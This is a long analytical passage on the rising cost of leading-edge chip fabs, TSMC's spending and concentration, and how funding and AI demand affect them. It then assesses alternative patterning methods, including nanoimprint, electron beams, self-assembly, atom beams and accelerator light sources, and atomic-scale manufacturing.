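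On 10 November 2026, TSMC's board approved $40.9 billion of capital spending, which brought its approvals for the year to $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). About 48 percent of the November sum is for advanced-process equipment. The approvals show what TSMC intends to build, but they permit spending over several years, so adding them to the annual budget or dividing them by one year's revenue would be misleading.

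### Equipment and the memory makers

Sales of chipmaking equipment, which cover memory as well as logic, are the easiest way to answer the same question for the whole industry. In July, the trade association SEMI (2026) forecast that these sales would grow 23 percent to $165.9 billion in 2026 and reach $229 billion in 2028. They were about 17 percent of chip sales in 2025 and would fall to about 9 percent in 2026.

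If memory sales are held at their 2025 level, equipment comes to about 16 percent of chip sales in 2026, almost the same as the year before, so the burden of building fabs has not halved in a year. Equipment makers also can't expand as fast as chip prices can rise, and TSMC told analysts in October that equipment was in short supply. SEMI's equipment forecast also predates the latest increase in the chip forecast.

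Memory makers, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have the money for now. The $793 billion increase in memory sales is almost five times what all the world's chipmakers together will spend on equipment in 2026. But spending it on new fabs is risky, because a fab ordered at the top of a boom may open after prices have fallen.

### From 20 firms to three

The number of leading-edge chipmakers has stopped falling only because so few are left. The table's figures for older generations come from the 2012 count reproduced in *Slowing Moore's Law*.

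| Process generation | Companies making leading-edge logic chips |
|---|---|
| 130 nm | 20 |
| 22 or 20 nm | 5 |
| 16 or 14 nm | 4 at first: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries |
| 7 nm | 3: Intel, Samsung and TSMC |
| 5 and 3 nm | the same 3 |
| 2 nm and its equivalents | the same 3, with Rapidus of Japan trying to join |

The table leaves out companies that reached a generation years after the leaders. The most important is SMIC of China, which makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines because export controls prevent it from buying them. GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14 nm process instead of developing its own, so even at that generation there were fewer independently developed processes than companies making the chips.

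Most of the companies that dropped out still sell chips. They closed or stopped upgrading their fabs and sent their advanced designs to foundries, which pool demand by making chips for other firms. Suppose a chip designer needs 5,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, a tenth of the output of a $28 billion fab. If it built the fab for itself and left the remaining capacity idle, spreading the capital cost over five years of production would add about $93,000 to the cost of each wafer. If nine similar companies also used the fab, it would add about $9,300.

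A foundry can also keep its fabs full when one customer has a bad year, and can continue using old equipment for customers who don't need the newest process. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. Scale attracts more customers. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC put its share of a broadly defined foundry industry, including packaging and testing, at 34 percent, up from 28 percent the year before.

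Serving many customers protects a foundry less when they all depend on the same market. High-performance computing, mostly for AI, made up 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Smartphones' share fell to 21 percent.

### What happens if one firm remains

The industry has little more to gain from concentration, because the three remaining companies are far from equal in size. If TSMC already had 80 percent of leading-edge revenue, taking over the rest would raise its revenue by only a quarter, which would offset less than three years of rising fab prices at the rate since 1995. If the three were equal, a merger would triple the revenue behind each new generation and offset about 13 years of price increases.

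A sole surviving chipmaker would have less reason to hurry, because each new process would mostly take sales from its own old one. Suppose the old process earns $30 billion a year, and a new one would raise this to $36 billion but cost an extra $10 billion a year. A monopolist would lose $4 billion a year by introducing it. If a rival were about to launch a similar process that would cut the old process's earnings to $15 billion, spending the same $10 billion would bring in $21 billion more than doing nothing, so the company would go ahead.

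Even a monopolist might keep developing new generations of chips. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and it still developed the high-NA version, because a company that wants to grow has to give its existing customers a reason to buy again. With a single foundry, the industry would also avoid paying for the same research more than once. Progress seems more likely to become slower and more expensive than to stop.

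The loss of alternative suppliers may matter more. When Intel's 10 nm process ran two years late, customers who needed better chips could get them from TSMC, which had overtaken Intel by then. With only one company at the leading edge, a similar delay would hold back everyone.

### Other people's money

Chipmakers can pay for fabs with outside money as well as their own revenue. Customers, governments and would-be competitors have all contributed, for reasons ranging from securing supply to national defence.

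**Customers.** During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, some chip buyers paid foundries in advance to reserve capacity. The foundry deducts the deposit from later bills. Deposits reduce the amount each wafer has to contribute, because they replace capital on which investors would want a high return. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab, each wafer has to contribute $16,200 if investors want 20 percent a year. If customers lend half the money without interest, this drops to about $11,400, but the customers take on some of the investors' risk.

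Chipmakers have done the same for their own suppliers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 percent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to contribute almost €1.4 billion to its research, partly to speed up EUV development.

In November 2026 TSMC approved investments of up to $500 million each in the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*). These companies' need for computing is a large part of the demand for TSMC's chips. The investments are tiny next to a $62 billion budget, so they hardly affect TSMC's finances, but they make it depend slightly more on the success of AI.

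**Governments.** The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants and other manufacturing incentives, and created a 25 percent tax credit for fabs and their equipment. A 2025 law raised the credit to 35 percent for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. China set up the third round of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. The $39 billion and the Chinese fund are both meant to last for years, and each is smaller than TSMC's capital budget for 2026.

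The tax credit is probably the most valuable of the American measures for a company building at TSMC's scale. If the whole price qualifies, the credit reduces the cost of a $28 billion fab to $18.2 billion, which is less than a 3 nm fab costs without the credit. But the credit lowers the cost only once. If fab prices keep growing at the rate they have since 1995, the cost after the credit will return to $28 billion in about five years, and a government would have to keep raising the subsidy to hold it below that.

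**Rapidus.** Japan is funding a new competitor, Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 and aims to start volume production at 2 nm in 2027. It showed its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. In late 2025 the government planned to bring its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion, roughly $19 billion, by fiscal 2027. That is less than the price of one large 2 nm fab, and Rapidus still has to find the customers to fill its own. Meanwhile, TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second Japanese plant from 2028.

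For decades, Intel could afford to build fabs just for its own processors. In its July 2025 quarterly report, it warned that it might pause or abandon its next major process, 14A, if it couldn't win a significant outside customer. The following month, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. In January 2026, Intel said it expected customers to make firm decisions on 14A between the second half of that year and the first half of 2027.

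The warning is the clearest recent example of Colwell's mechanism, in which a company stops because it doubts that the next generation will be profitable. It also shows the limits of state money. A government can lower the cost of a fab or buy shares in its owner, but even $8.9 billion in support doesn't provide the orders a fab needs.

Elon Musk, a large buyer of AI chips, wants his own chip factory, called Terafab, which would also make him an investor in chip production. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, confirmed in October 2026 that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity. According to 张, Wei said that several kinds of partnership were possible but that TSMC would have to run the fab. They had not reached an agreement. TSMC had also sent a team to Texas to look at sites for its own expansion.

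Under such an arrangement, Musk would supply the money and TSMC the knowledge of how to get good yields, the two things a leading-edge fab needs. This could bring in a good deal of capital, but the number of companies that can make the chips would stay the same.

### If AI demand falls back

Nearly all of this growth depends on AI. In Gartner's August forecast, AI data centres account for 36.5 percent of the industry's revenue in 2026 and more than 53 percent by 2030. Demand from these data centres is also causing the memory shortage.

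Some of the investment in AI is funded by borrowing, which the Bank of England warned about in November 2026. The IMF had given a similar warning in October, reported in Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If lenders lost confidence, the cloud companies could cancel orders within months, but a chipmaker couldn't get back the money it had spent on a half-built fab.

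TSMC's Wei told analysts that the company was planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting sales of consumer products. TSMC has also sent staff to check the progress and power supply of American data centres, and was satisfied with what they found. These checks reduce the risk of building for orders that customers can't use, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the data centres will earn enough to repay their lenders.

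### If revenue halves

The industry's revenue could plausibly fall by half. If memory sales returned to their 2025 level, total sales would drop 44 percent from the 2026 forecast. A 14 percent fall in other chip sales would bring the drop to 50 percent. The industry would then sell about $902 billion of chips, still 13 percent more than in 2025.

TSMC makes little money from memory, so halving its revenue as well is a severe test. If its other sales stayed the same, its sales for high-performance computing would have to fall by almost three-quarters. The scenario assumes that this happens by 2028 and that TSMC's revenue then grows 4.7 percent a year, in line with recent growth in world output. The price of a 2 nm fab or its successor starts at $28 billion and keeps rising 8.5 percent a year. The last two columns assume that all capital expenditure goes on such fabs.

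| Year | TSMC's revenue | Price of a fab | Fabs a year at 35 percent capital intensity | Fabs a year at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $176 billion | $28 billion | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2028 | $88 billion | $33 billion | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2032 | $106 billion | $46 billion | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2036 | $127 billion | $63 billion | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2046 | $201 billion | $143 billion | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If TSMC put 35 percent of its revenue into capital spending, it could build at least one new fab every two years, the usual interval between generations, until the mid-2040s. If 70 percent of that money went to leading-edge fabs and the rest to packaging, older processes and research, it could keep that pace only until the mid-2030s. It could then spend a larger share of its revenue, as it did in 2021, or wait three years between generations instead of two.

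TSMC could probably also survive the fall itself. At its recent margins, it spends about $60 billion a year on making its chips and $14 billion on research and overheads. Even if it cut none of these costs, revenue of $88 billion would still leave an operating profit of $14 billion. Its cash and securities alone would cover four years of capital expenditure at the reduced rate.

TSMC's willingness to build is more doubtful. It would have good reason to delay after such a crash, because many of its fabs would be half empty and customers short of money might prefer discounted 3 nm wafers to a more expensive new process. Its competitors would be under much more pressure, since Intel needs new customers to justify 14A, Rapidus has no older business to support it, and Samsung would also lose much of its memory profit. A crash would therefore be more likely to leave TSMC as the only company at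 the leading edge than to leave none there.

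## Patterning chips without photolithography

If a cheap machine could print the same patterns as ASML's photolithography tools, a new fab might cost much less, and some of the companies that gave up on leading-edge chips might be able to return. Candidates include stamping the pattern into the resist, drawing it with a beam of electrons or atoms, and coating the wafer with a plastic that separates into fine stripes by itself. Some companies want to keep photolithography but replace its light source.

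### How much a cheaper machine could save

Lithography accounts for about a quarter of chipmakers' spending on wafer processing equipment. Patel (2022), in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, estimated its share at 22 percent and argued that ASML's own figures, which implied about 30 percent, were too high. In 2025, ASML's sales were €32.7 billion, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, of which €8.2 billion came from upgrades and maintenance, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The remaining €24.5 billion, or about $27.7 billion, came from new machines. SEMI puts worldwide sales of wafer fab equipment that year at $116.9 billion, so ASML's machines made up 24 percent.

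The share varies widely by type of chip. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put it at only 10 to 12 percent for flash memory. Rao (2025), in *Wafer Fab Equipment Trends at 2nm*, puts it at nearly half for 2 nm chips.

Half looks too high if it covers only the machines that expose wafers. SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved* quotes an estimate by the toolmaker Applied Materials that each EUV exposure and the etching that follows need about $350 million of equipment in a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month. Applied Materials sells a machine that replaces some of those exposures, so it has no reason to understate their cost. At that rate, a fab half that size would need about $4.4 billion of equipment for the 25 EUV exposures in TSMC's first 3 nm process.

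If a $28 billion fab contains $22.4 billion of equipment, half of that is $11.2 billion, which leaves $6.8 billion for older lithography machines. These cost $20 million to $50 million each, according to TrendForce (2025). Even at the top price, $6.8 billion would buy 136 of them, enough to expose every wafer about 300 times. That is far more than any chip needs, so Rao's figure probably includes other equipment.

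Lithography is a smaller share of the whole fab's cost than of the equipment bill, because the building accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the total, according to Quartz (2026). Suppose the building is 20 percent of the $28 billion fab's cost and the lithography machines are free. If those machines would have been a quarter of the equipment bill, the fab would still cost $22.4 billion, and prices rising at 8.5 percent a year would cancel the saving in less than three years. If they would have been half the bill, the fab would cost $16.8 billion, and the saving would last a little over six years.

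A new method can save more than this if it also removes other steps, such as the extra coating and etching that double exposure requires. By Applied Materials' figures, removing five EUV exposures would save $875 million on equipment in a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month, plus about $350 per wafer in running costs. These savings are worthwhile, but the equipment saving is only 3 percent of the price of the fab.

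### Nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography is the nearest thing to a direct replacement. Canon, which also makes conventional lithography tools, sells a nanoimprint machine called the FPA-1200NZ2C. It patterns the wafer one patch at a time:

1. Before production starts, an electron-beam tool writes the pattern into a master template, and another machine makes working copies.
2. The nanoimprint machine jets tiny drops of liquid resist onto one patch of the wafer.
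3. It presses a working template onto the drops, and the liquid flows into the grooves.
4. Ultraviolet light shines through the template and hardens the resist.
5. The machine lifts the template off and moves to the next patch. Once it has covered the wafer, ordinary etching tools take over.

Nanoimprint lithography has no lens to blur the pattern, so the template sets the resolution. *Canon announces alternative to EUV litho for writing 5nm circuitry* gives a minimum line width of 14 nm, close to the 13 nm of a standard EUV machine. The Japanese printing company DNP plans to mass-produce templates for 1.4 nm-class chips in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*. The same article says Canon's machine can sell for much less than an EUV machine, and Canon claims it uses up to 90 percent less power.

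The tools have also become faster. According to Patsnap, a company that sells patent data, Canon's pilot machine of 2015 and 2016 processed 15 wafers an hour, with about one defect per square centimetre, and its templates wore out in fewer than 100 wafers, or less than seven hours. *Canon announces alternative to EUV litho for writing 5nm circuitry* (2023) reports that a later Canon paper gave a throughput of 90 wafers an hour.

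Alignment is harder to fix. Each layer must line up with the one below, and Canon specifies an error of 4 nm or less. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of thumb that the error should be at most a tenth of the feature size, which is 1.4 nm for 14 nm lines. It puts the error of ASML's latest EUV machines at about 0.9 nm. So Canon's machine can print lines almost as fine as EUV can, but can't yet place them accurately enough for the densest layers of a processor.

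Defects are a problem because the template touches the wafer. A trapped particle can damage the template, which then prints the same flaw repeatedly. The template is also the same size as the pattern it prints, so its flaws print at full size, whereas a photolithography tool shrinks the mask's image and any flaws in it fourfold, as Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* explains.

Under the yield formula used earlier, if each imprinted layer had one fatal defect per square centimetre, 37 percent of 1 cm² chips would survive one layer and fewer than one in 20,000 would survive ten. For 90 percent to survive ten layers, Canon would have to reduce defects to about a hundredth of the pilot machine's level.

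Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, accept that the method could in theory match or beat EUV, but see no clear way past its practical problems. ASML's Sander Hofman, in a newsletter quoted by Innovation Origins, also objects that pressing is slow and slightly distorts the wafer, which spoils the alignment of later layers. Hofman works for Canon's competitor, but Canon's own figure supports him on alignment.

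Memory is an obvious first use because a flash chip can carry spare cells to replace faulty ones. The flash maker Kioxia has tested Canon's technology. But lithography makes up the smallest share of equipment costs in flash. If lithography is 12 percent of equipment costs, and equipment is 80 percent of the fab's cost, even free nanoimprint machines would cut the fab's cost by less than 10 percent.

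Canon delivered its first commercial FPA-1200NZ2C in 2024 to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research centre that is studying the machine (Tom's Hardware, *Canon delivers first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute*). Optical chips, which guide light instead of switching currents, may be an easier market for nanoimprint because they usually need fewer finely aligned layers. In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Prinano said it had used nanoimprint to make optical chips on 200 mm wafers and had cut costs by 90 percent (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, describes a debate over whether the method can give good yields in volume or work for other kinds of chip.

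### Writing with electrons

An electron-beam tool needs no mask or template. A computer steers a narrow beam across the resist and switches it on wherever the pattern requires. The beam can draw lines under 10 nm wide, and an engineer can change the design by editing a file.

The industry already depends on electron beams to make its masks. A mask may take many hours to write, but a fab can then use it on thousands of wafers. Writing directly on the wafers means drawing every chip separately, and the time this takes follows from a short formula:

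exposure time = dose × patterned area ÷ beam current

The dose is the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs. Take these values for one layer:

- dose: 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, which suits a fairly sensitive resist
- patterned area: 353 square centimetres, half the surface of a 300 mm wafer
- beam current: 10 nanoamps

The wafer needs 30 × 353 ≈ 10,600 microcoulombs, or 0.0106 coulombs. A current of 10 nanoamps takes 1.06 million seconds, or just over 12 days, to deliver that.

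ASML rates its current standard EUV machine at a little over 200 wafers an hour, or about 18 seconds per wafer. To match that speed, an electron-beam tool would have to deliver 590 microamps, equal to 59,000 beams of 10 nanoamps each.

A Dutch company, Mapper Lithography, built a machine with more beams than that. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019) describes a tool with 65,000 parallel beams that processed one wafer an hour, with patterns fine enough for 28 nm chips. Assuming the same dose and area, each beam carried about 45 picoamps, less than 1/200 of the current in the example.

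| | Total current needed | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One beam of 10 nanoamps | 0.01 microamps | 12 days |
| Mapper's FLX-1200, with 65,000 beams | 2.9 microamps | 1 hour |
| A five-minute exposure | 35 microamps | 5 minutes |
| The same speed as an EUV machine | 590 microamps | 18 seconds |

If each beam carried the same current as Mapper's, matching the EUV machine would take 13 million beams, or 200 of Mapper's machines. This may slightly overstate EUV's throughput. Patel wrote in 2022 that ASML's throughput figures often assumed a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and that he had heard of Samsung using as much as 60. But even at only 100 wafers an hour, an EUV machine would process as many wafers as 100 FLX-1200s.

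Engineers can't simply turn up the current, because electrons crowded into the same column repel one another and land over a wider spot. Splitting the current into thousands of beams helps only up to a point, since neighbouring beams also repel each other. Faster electrons have less time to drift apart, but more of them pass through the resist without changing it, which raises the dose needed. Designers can also build several separate columns, but then they have to pay for all of them and keep them aligned.

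A more sensitive resist would shorten the exposure, but shot noise, the random variation in how many particles land in one place, limits how sensitive it can be. A dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre is about 1.9 electrons per square nanometre, so a hole 10 nm square receives 187 electrons on average. The typical variation is the square root of that number, about 14 electrons or 7 percent. Roughly one hole in 100,000 would receive at least 30 percent fewer electrons than average, so a chip with a billion holes would have about 10,000 that might fail. Halving the variation requires four times the dose, which takes four times as long.

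The tool also has to control when each beam switches. If it divides the wafer into squares 5 nm across and sends one bit for each, a wafer needs 2.8 quadrillion bits. Delivering them in 18 seconds requires about 157 terabits a second. Photolithography doesn't need this data stream because the mask holds the whole pattern and the light copies it in one sweep.

### Why Mapper failed

ASML considered electron beams around 2000 and concluded that they would never be fast enough, according to Bits&Chips. Mapper, which grew out of Delft University of Technology, spent years trying to prove otherwise. Steggemann (2018) describes its plan to increase the number of beams in each unit from 65,000 to more than a million, which would let each unit process over 5,000 wafers a month, or about seven an hour. Clusters of units would exceed 40 wafers an hour, but matching one EUV machine would still have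 taken nearly thirty units.

By then EUV was working. Mapper turned to a task that masks can't do, making every chip on a wafer different, for example by giving each a unique security code. The Pentagon was apparently interested. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, thought this market would support "one tool a year at most".

A rough calculation supports him. Scotten Jones estimated that a 28 nm mask set cost $1.2 million. If a chip has 40 patterned layers, and each takes an hour on an electron-beam machine that costs $1,000 an hour to own and run, writing a wafer costs $40,000. Going without masks therefore saves money only on runs of fewer than about 30 wafers. Spread over 100,000 wafers, the masks cost $12 per wafer. Some customers need runs of fewer than 30 wafers, but too few to pay for developing such a complicated machine.

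Mapper, which had about 270 employees, went bankrupt in December 2018. Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018) says that Mapper's auditor had warned every year that the company might not survive, and that it finally failed when the Dutch government called in its loans. The following month ASML (2019) agreed to buy Mapper's patents and other intellectual property, and said it intended to offer jobs to most of the staff, but it did not continue the technology. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*, Multibeam of California was then the only company left in the market for multi-beam lithography.

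Multibeam has survived by going after jobs that photolithography does badly or too expensively. In July 2026 Multibeam (2026) announced its first order from Taiwan, for a second-generation machine due in 2027. National Tsing Hua University will use it for research and joint projects with chipmakers, mainly in advanced packaging, where the tool draws the fine wiring that connects several chips. Multibeam's other customers include the American foundry SkyWater, and it lists optical chips, quantum devices and rapid prototypes among the uses. None of these uses competes with EUV for the main layers of a processor.

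A more ambitious Russian project aims to cut the time needed to expose a wafer from two weeks to five minutes. Two weeks is close to the 12 days calculated above for a single beam. TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production* reported in August 2026 that the developers had built and tested the multi-beam electron source, but not the complete machine. At five minutes per wafer, the machine would still be only about a seventeenth as fast as an EUV machine.

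### Patterns that assemble themselves

Directed self-assembly forms fine lines using a block copolymer, a long molecule made of two different plastics joined end to end. The two plastics tend to separate, like oil and water, but the bond between them stops them from moving far apart. They settle into stripes or columns, with a spacing that depends on the length of the molecules.

1. A photolithography tool prints a sparse pattern of guide lines.
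2. A coating machine spreads the copolymer over the wafer.
3. An oven heats the wafer until the two plastics separate and line up with the guides.
4. An etching tool removes one plastic and leaves the other as a mask for the layer below.

If the guides are 96 nm apart and the copolymer repeats every 24 nm, each guide produces four lines. The pattern forms across the whole wafer at once, in coaters and ovens much like those a fab already owns, so throughput and tool prices are not the main obstacles. If the heating takes several minutes, a fab can add ovens.

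The molecules form only repeating patterns, but a processor needs lines that stop and connections in irregular places, so further exposures have to cut the stripes to length. Occasionally the stripes join or branch where they shouldn't, and one such mistake can ruin a chip. The guides determine where everything goes, so the pattern can be aligned no more accurately than the photolithography tool aligned the guides.

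For these reasons, self-assembly is more useful as an aid to photolithography than as a replacement for it. The copolymer can smooth the rough edges of an EUV pattern, which may let a chipmaker use a lower dose of light and expose more wafers an hour. Patel and Koch's team expects Intel to use it this way in its 14A process, where it would help make single high-NA exposures affordable. That would make the high-NA machines, which cost $400 million each, more attractive to buy.

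### Beams of neutral atoms

Helium atoms have no electric charge, so a beam of them avoids the repulsion that limits electron tools. Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company founded in 2022, wants to use such beams to print chips. Its method uses metastable helium atoms, which carry extra energy and release it when they hit a surface, changing the resist there. The atoms first pass through a mask full of tiny holes. Weak attractive forces at the edges of each hole bend their paths, and the mask's design must account for this. eeNews Europe's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* reports that the method should allow 2 nm features.

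Cherney and Nellis misleadingly compare the width of Lace's beam, 0.1 nm, with the wavelength of the light in ASML's machines, 13.5 nm. Helium atoms moving at a kilometre a second have a wavelength of about 0.1 nm, so they blur far less than that light does. But the size of the printed feature also depends on the mask and the resist.

Shot noise would remain too, because the atoms would arrive just as randomly as electrons do. To give each hole as many atoms as it got electrons in the earlier example, the tool would have to put about 66 quadrillion atoms on every wafer, and it would have to do so within seconds to match EUV's speed.

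Lace raised $40 million in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Lace raises $40M to replace chip-making light with helium atoms* (2026). In *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho*, van Gerven (2026) gives the amount as €40 million and says the money will take the company from experimental setups to industrial systems. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the technology as a proof of concept. The project aimed to build a working prototype, test it with the Belgian research centre imec, and have a product on the market by 2031. Any effect on fab costs is therefore at least five years away, and there are no public figures for throughput, defect rates or tool prices on which to base an estimate.

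### Keeping photolithography but changing the light

Other start-ups propose to keep masks and resist but generate the light with a particle accelerator. xLight, a Californian company, wants to supply EUV light to ASML's existing machines. Substrate, in San Francisco, has built its own X-ray tool and plans to make chips with it.

xLight is developing a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swerve from side to side and give off light, and the light pushes them into bunches that radiate in step, which makes it much brighter. This would replace the droplets of molten tin in today's machines, which Nguyen (2026), in *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography*, calls inefficient. Nguyen works for xLight.

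More light would allow a higher dose at the same speed, which would reduce shot noise. Patel, Koch and their co-authors expect only a gradual improvement, because the machines would soon reach other limits, such as how fast the wafer can move and how hot the mirrors can get. As of October 2025, xLight had not exposed any wafers. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a final award of $150 million to build and demonstrate a prototype in Albany, New York.

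Even if it works, xLight's laser could make it harder for small companies to enter chipmaking. One laser outside the fab would serve up to 20 EUV machines. A company that needs only one or two machines would have to pay for a whole laser and leave most of its capacity unused, or share one with a neighbouring company.

Substrate's promises are much bolder. The company announced itself in October 2025 with $100 million in funding and said it would cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from about $100,000 to $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. It aims to start volume production in 2028, according to TrendForce.

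Substrate has printed 12 nm features and contact holes 30 nm apart in one exposure, using an X-ray source at a US national laboratory. Patel and colleagues consider the images impressive and say that outside contacts also believe the tool is real. Their company, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they say the people who did the technical analysis had no access to Substrate's confidential information. They also note that the lines in the images repeat every 36 nm, while chips at 2 nm and beyond need about 20 to 22 nm, and that the stated alignment error of 1.6 nm is too large for the most critical layers.

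X-rays can pass through the resist and damage the transistors underneath. They also knock electrons loose, which spread through the resist and blur the pattern. X-ray photons carry more energy than EUV photons, so the same dose contains fewer of them. At 6.5 nm, each photon has about twice the energy of an EUV photon, which raises the shot noise by around 44 percent. Substrate hasn't disclosed the wavelength it uses.

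Substrate's $10,000 price target looks doubtful even if the machine works perfectly. A 2 nm wafer reportedly costs about $30,000, not $100,000, so the target is a third of the current price rather than a tenth. A $28 billion fab adds $9,333 of capital cost to each wafer. If capital is 60 percent of the cost of making a wafer, the total is about $15,600. If lithography were half of all equipment costs and Substrate got it for free, the total would fall by 24 percent to about $11,800, which is still above $10,000 before any profit. SemiAnalysis' model, with the most favourable assumptions, gives a 25 percent saving for a 5 nm-class process. To reach its target, Substrate would have to cut the cost of other steps, where it has shown much less, or accept far lower margins than TSMC does.

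X-ray lithography has also disappointed before. Researchers at MIT made working devices with it in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. Hutcheson writes in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* that Substrate's approach closely resembles IBM's. The earlier work lost out because conventional photolithography kept improving and already had factories, suppliers and trained engineers. Substrate has a better opportunity because the tools it wants to replace now cost up to $400 million each. But it also plans to develop a complete manufacturing process and run its own fabs, so it would have to raise the sums that drove other companies out.

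Inversion Semiconductor, also in San Francisco, is at an earlier stage. It plans to use a powerful laser to turn gas into plasma and accelerate electrons in it, which would make the accelerator much smaller. 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports that the company hopes to make chips 15 times faster, using 500 million pulses of light a second, compared with 50,000 in ASML's machines. A resist responds to the total dose of light, so the speed also depends on the energy in each pulse. Inversion has raised $500,000 from investors and won a $750,000 government award that it shares with a national laboratory. The laser is still about 30 metres long, and the company says a test machine is several years away.

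## Molecular manufacturing and small factories

More radical proposals would change the whole factory, not just the machines that print patterns on chips. Some researchers want to build circuits from molecules or single atoms, using chemistry to achieve the precision that chipmakers now get from ASML's machines. Several start-ups want to keep ordinary manufacturing methods but make factories small enough for a university or small company to afford.

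### Jurvetson's case for molecular electronics

Jurvetson (2004), in *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics and Nanotechnology*, cited the cost of fabs as one reason the industry would have to abandon the silicon transistor. He put the price of a fab at $3 billion and said it was doubling every three years. At that rate, a fab would cost about $480 billion in 2026, roughly 17 times the price of a 2 nm fab.

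Jurvetson proposed putting the complexity into the molecule instead. A chemist designs a molecule that can hold a charge or act as a switch, makes it in bulk and spreads it over a prepared wafer. The molecules bond only to certain exposed patches, so no machine has to position them. He expected memory to come first because memory chips are regular grids, without the irregular wiring of a processor.

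His main example was ZettaCore, a company his firm had invested in. Its molecules resembled chlorophyll and stored data by gaining or losing electrons. By 2004 ZettaCore had a working one-megabit chip and had tested the technology over a trillion read and write cycles.

ZettaCore still needed a fab, though, because it added the molecules at the end, after a standard process had made the wiring, amplifiers and decoders. Jurvetson saw this as an advantage, since a chipmaker could adopt the molecules without changing any earlier step. But the chipmaker would still have to pay for those steps, and lithography would still determine how closely the patches could be spaced.

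In a shorter version of the essay, Jurvetson predicted that silicon transistors would be as obsolete as vacuum tubes within 25 years, or by 2029. That now looks very unlikely. He had himself identified one of the main difficulties, which he called the "interface problem". A Pentium chip is useless without a package, a circuit board and a power supply, and the industry had developed the larger parts before the smaller ones. Molecular machines have no such parts to connect them to the outside world.

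### Building with single atoms

Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* went much further, proposing machines that would press reactive molecules against chosen points on a workpiece so that they bonded there, a process called mechanosynthesis. Ralph Merkle, another early advocate, co-wrote a 2006 theoretical study of tools that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond.

John Randall of Zyvex Labs, a Texas company that works on atomic-scale manufacturing, makes a recent version of the case in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). He compares adopting atomic-scale manufacturing with the switch from analogue to digital electronics. A digital circuit tolerates noise because it treats every signal as a 0 or a 1. Similarly, an atom either bonds at a site or doesn't, and all atoms of an element are the same size. A tool would only have to bring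 the atom within about 0.1 nm of the right place, and bonding would pull it into its exact position.

Randall calls the long-term plan an "Inverse Moore's Law". Manufacturers would start with tiny, perfect parts, perhaps cubes 10 nm across, and join them into larger ones. Today's laboratory instruments would make micromachines, which would make enormous numbers of even smaller machines. Advocates give this answer to the objection that building atom by atom is too slow. If each machine could make one copy of itself per round, 32 rounds would turn one machine into more than four billion. Nobody has built a machine that can do this, and Randall describes the throughput problem as daunting.

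Researchers can already do something similar on a flat surface, using a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the small current that flows between them. The method, called hydrogen depassivation lithography, works like this:

1. A researcher cleans a silicon crystal in a vacuum and covers it with a single layer of hydrogen atoms.
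2. The tip sends current into chosen hydrogen atoms and breaks their bonds, which leaves bare silicon.
3. The microscope takes an image of the result. The researcher can then remove an atom the tip missed or put back one it removed by mistake.
4. A gas containing phosphorus or arsenic reacts with the bare spots and leaves atoms of that element behind. These are dopants, impurities that change how silicon conducts.
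5. More silicon grows over the dopants at about one layer of atoms a minute, and ordinary cleanroom tools add the electrical contacts.

The largest device made this way comes from the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing. According to Quantum Computing Report's *SQC Launches Quantum Twins Simulator and Reports 15000 Qubit Register Fabrication*, it has 15,000 quantum dots, small groups of dopant atoms that can trap electrons, in a 100 by 150 grid. Silicon Quantum Computing's *SQC launches Quantum Twins* gives the placement accuracy as 0.13 nm. The device imitates the behaviour of electrons in materials and can't run ordinary programs. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (2025) describes a programmable machine with only 11 quantum bits, whose operations are more than 99 percent accurate.

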